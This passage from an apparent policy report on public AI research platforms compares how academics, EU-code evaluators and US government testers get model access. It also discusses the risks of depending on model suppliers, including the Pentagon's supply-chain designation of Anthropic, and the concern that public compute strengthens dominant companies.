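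The National Security Agency has a leading role in the tests. Its deputy director wanted access to "all" models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

| | Academic with company credits | Outside evaluator under the EU's code | US government tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The public version | The public version, and one with the fewest safeguards | A preview of a new model |
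| Timing | After release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release |
| Who decides on access | The company | The company, using published criteria after release | The company, since taking part is voluntary |
| Publication | The researcher decides, within the company's terms | The company can normally delay it by up to 30 business days | The White House hasn't explained how it will report results |

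Thirty days include about 21 business days, so a government tester who gets the whole period has slightly more time than is appropriate for most tests under the EU's code.

Keeping government tests secret has some advantages. An intelligence agency can compare a model's hacking skills with real attacks it knows about, and a company may show more to testers who won't publish. But other scientists can't check a secret result, and the public can't tell whether a company fixed the problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The government could publish its general methods and a summary of the results without revealing any attacks, and until it does, its tests are a poor substitute for academic research.

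### Dependence on suppliers

A research project that relies on a company's model can lose access at any time if the company retires the model, changes its terms or suspends the account. Open weights reduce this risk but don't remove it, because their licenses can also have conditions. According to Longpre and colleagues, Meta's license for Llama 2 ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit. The researcher would still have the weights but might have no right to use them.

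A government can also exclude a supplier. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the military's use of Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

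On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

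This argument is awkward for structured access, which depends on the company keeping control of its model. A company is more willing to share a model if it can change the filters or end the service later, but a government that relies on the model may see that power as a threat. The two sides could agree on a fixed version that the company can't change during the contract, but the company would then give up some of the control that made sharing acceptable to it.

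The designation's effect on research platforms is unclear. Anthropic was still among NAIRR's providers in January 2026, but that was months before the court rulings. NAIRR hasn't publicly reported that any researchers lost access to Claude because of the dispute. The White House invited Anthropic to its August meeting about the tests, so the government hadn't cut all ties with the company. The Pentagon's decision doesn't necessarily bind the National Science Foundation, but a university with military contracts might avoid Claude as a precaution, even for unrelated research.

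A platform can prepare for such losses by choosing an open-weight substitute for each project in advance. A chemist who uses Claude to sort through papers could switch with little trouble, but a researcher who studies Claude itself could not. The platform should make sure that projects studying a particular model save their prompts, answers and settings as they go, so the researchers can at least publish what they have found if they lose access.

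### Public money and dominant companies

A public platform may also strengthen the companies it depends on. Davies and Vipra call one version of this problem "value capture", in which the public pays for computing and private companies keep most of the benefit. A large company might train a model on a public machine and keep the profits. A government that hands out vouchers for commercial clouds may be subsidizing the biggest providers. Even a publicly owned machine usually contains chips from a dominant supplier, and governments often rely on that supplier to train people to use the chips.

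Davies and Vipra recommend that independent bodies with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies manage the platforms and allocate their resources. Officials could be required to wait before taking jobs with companies they have dealt with, and users could be required to publish their findings and share the models they train. The platforms could also set aside some capacity to test smaller companies' hardware. Davies and Vipra also want competition authorities to act, since research platforms can't fix a concentrated market by themselves.

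Their evidence comes mainly from documents, two expert discussions and more than 20 interviews with policymakers and experts. It supports the concern but doesn't measure how much any program has strengthened a company. They also acknowledge advantages. Vouchers, for example, leave some of the financial risk with private companies and spare governments from choosing the right hardware.

In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) emphasize the benefits of public compute. Universities earn little from producing knowledge that anyone can use, so they can't outbid companies for chips and would do less of this research without public help. Nagar and Eaves think the main fault of the US programs is that they are too small. They estimate that NAIRR's computing power equals roughly 5,000 H100s, which is probably too little for the country's researchers.

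Both concerns can be right, but addressing one can worsen the other. A much bigger NAIRR would help more researchers, but it would also buy many more chips from Nvidia or accept many more credits from Microsoft. Donated credits cost the public nothing at first, but researchers who build their projects around one company's tools may find it expensive to leave when the donation ends.

Setting conditions on how researchers use the money would partly address this problem. Companies can use EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers, if they commit to publishing their results. Besiroglu and colleagues would prioritize work that industry tends to neglect, such as interpretability, safety, and models for rare languages or neglected diseases. A company might still profit from selling the chips, but the public would get research that the market is unlikely to provide.

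The platform can also make it easy to leave a supplier of hosted models. With a shared interface like the one GovAI proposed, researchers could replace a company's model with an open-weight one by changing a line of code. This would strengthen the platform's bargaining position when a model company raises prices or tightens terms, though it wouldn't reduce the platform's dependence on Nvidia.
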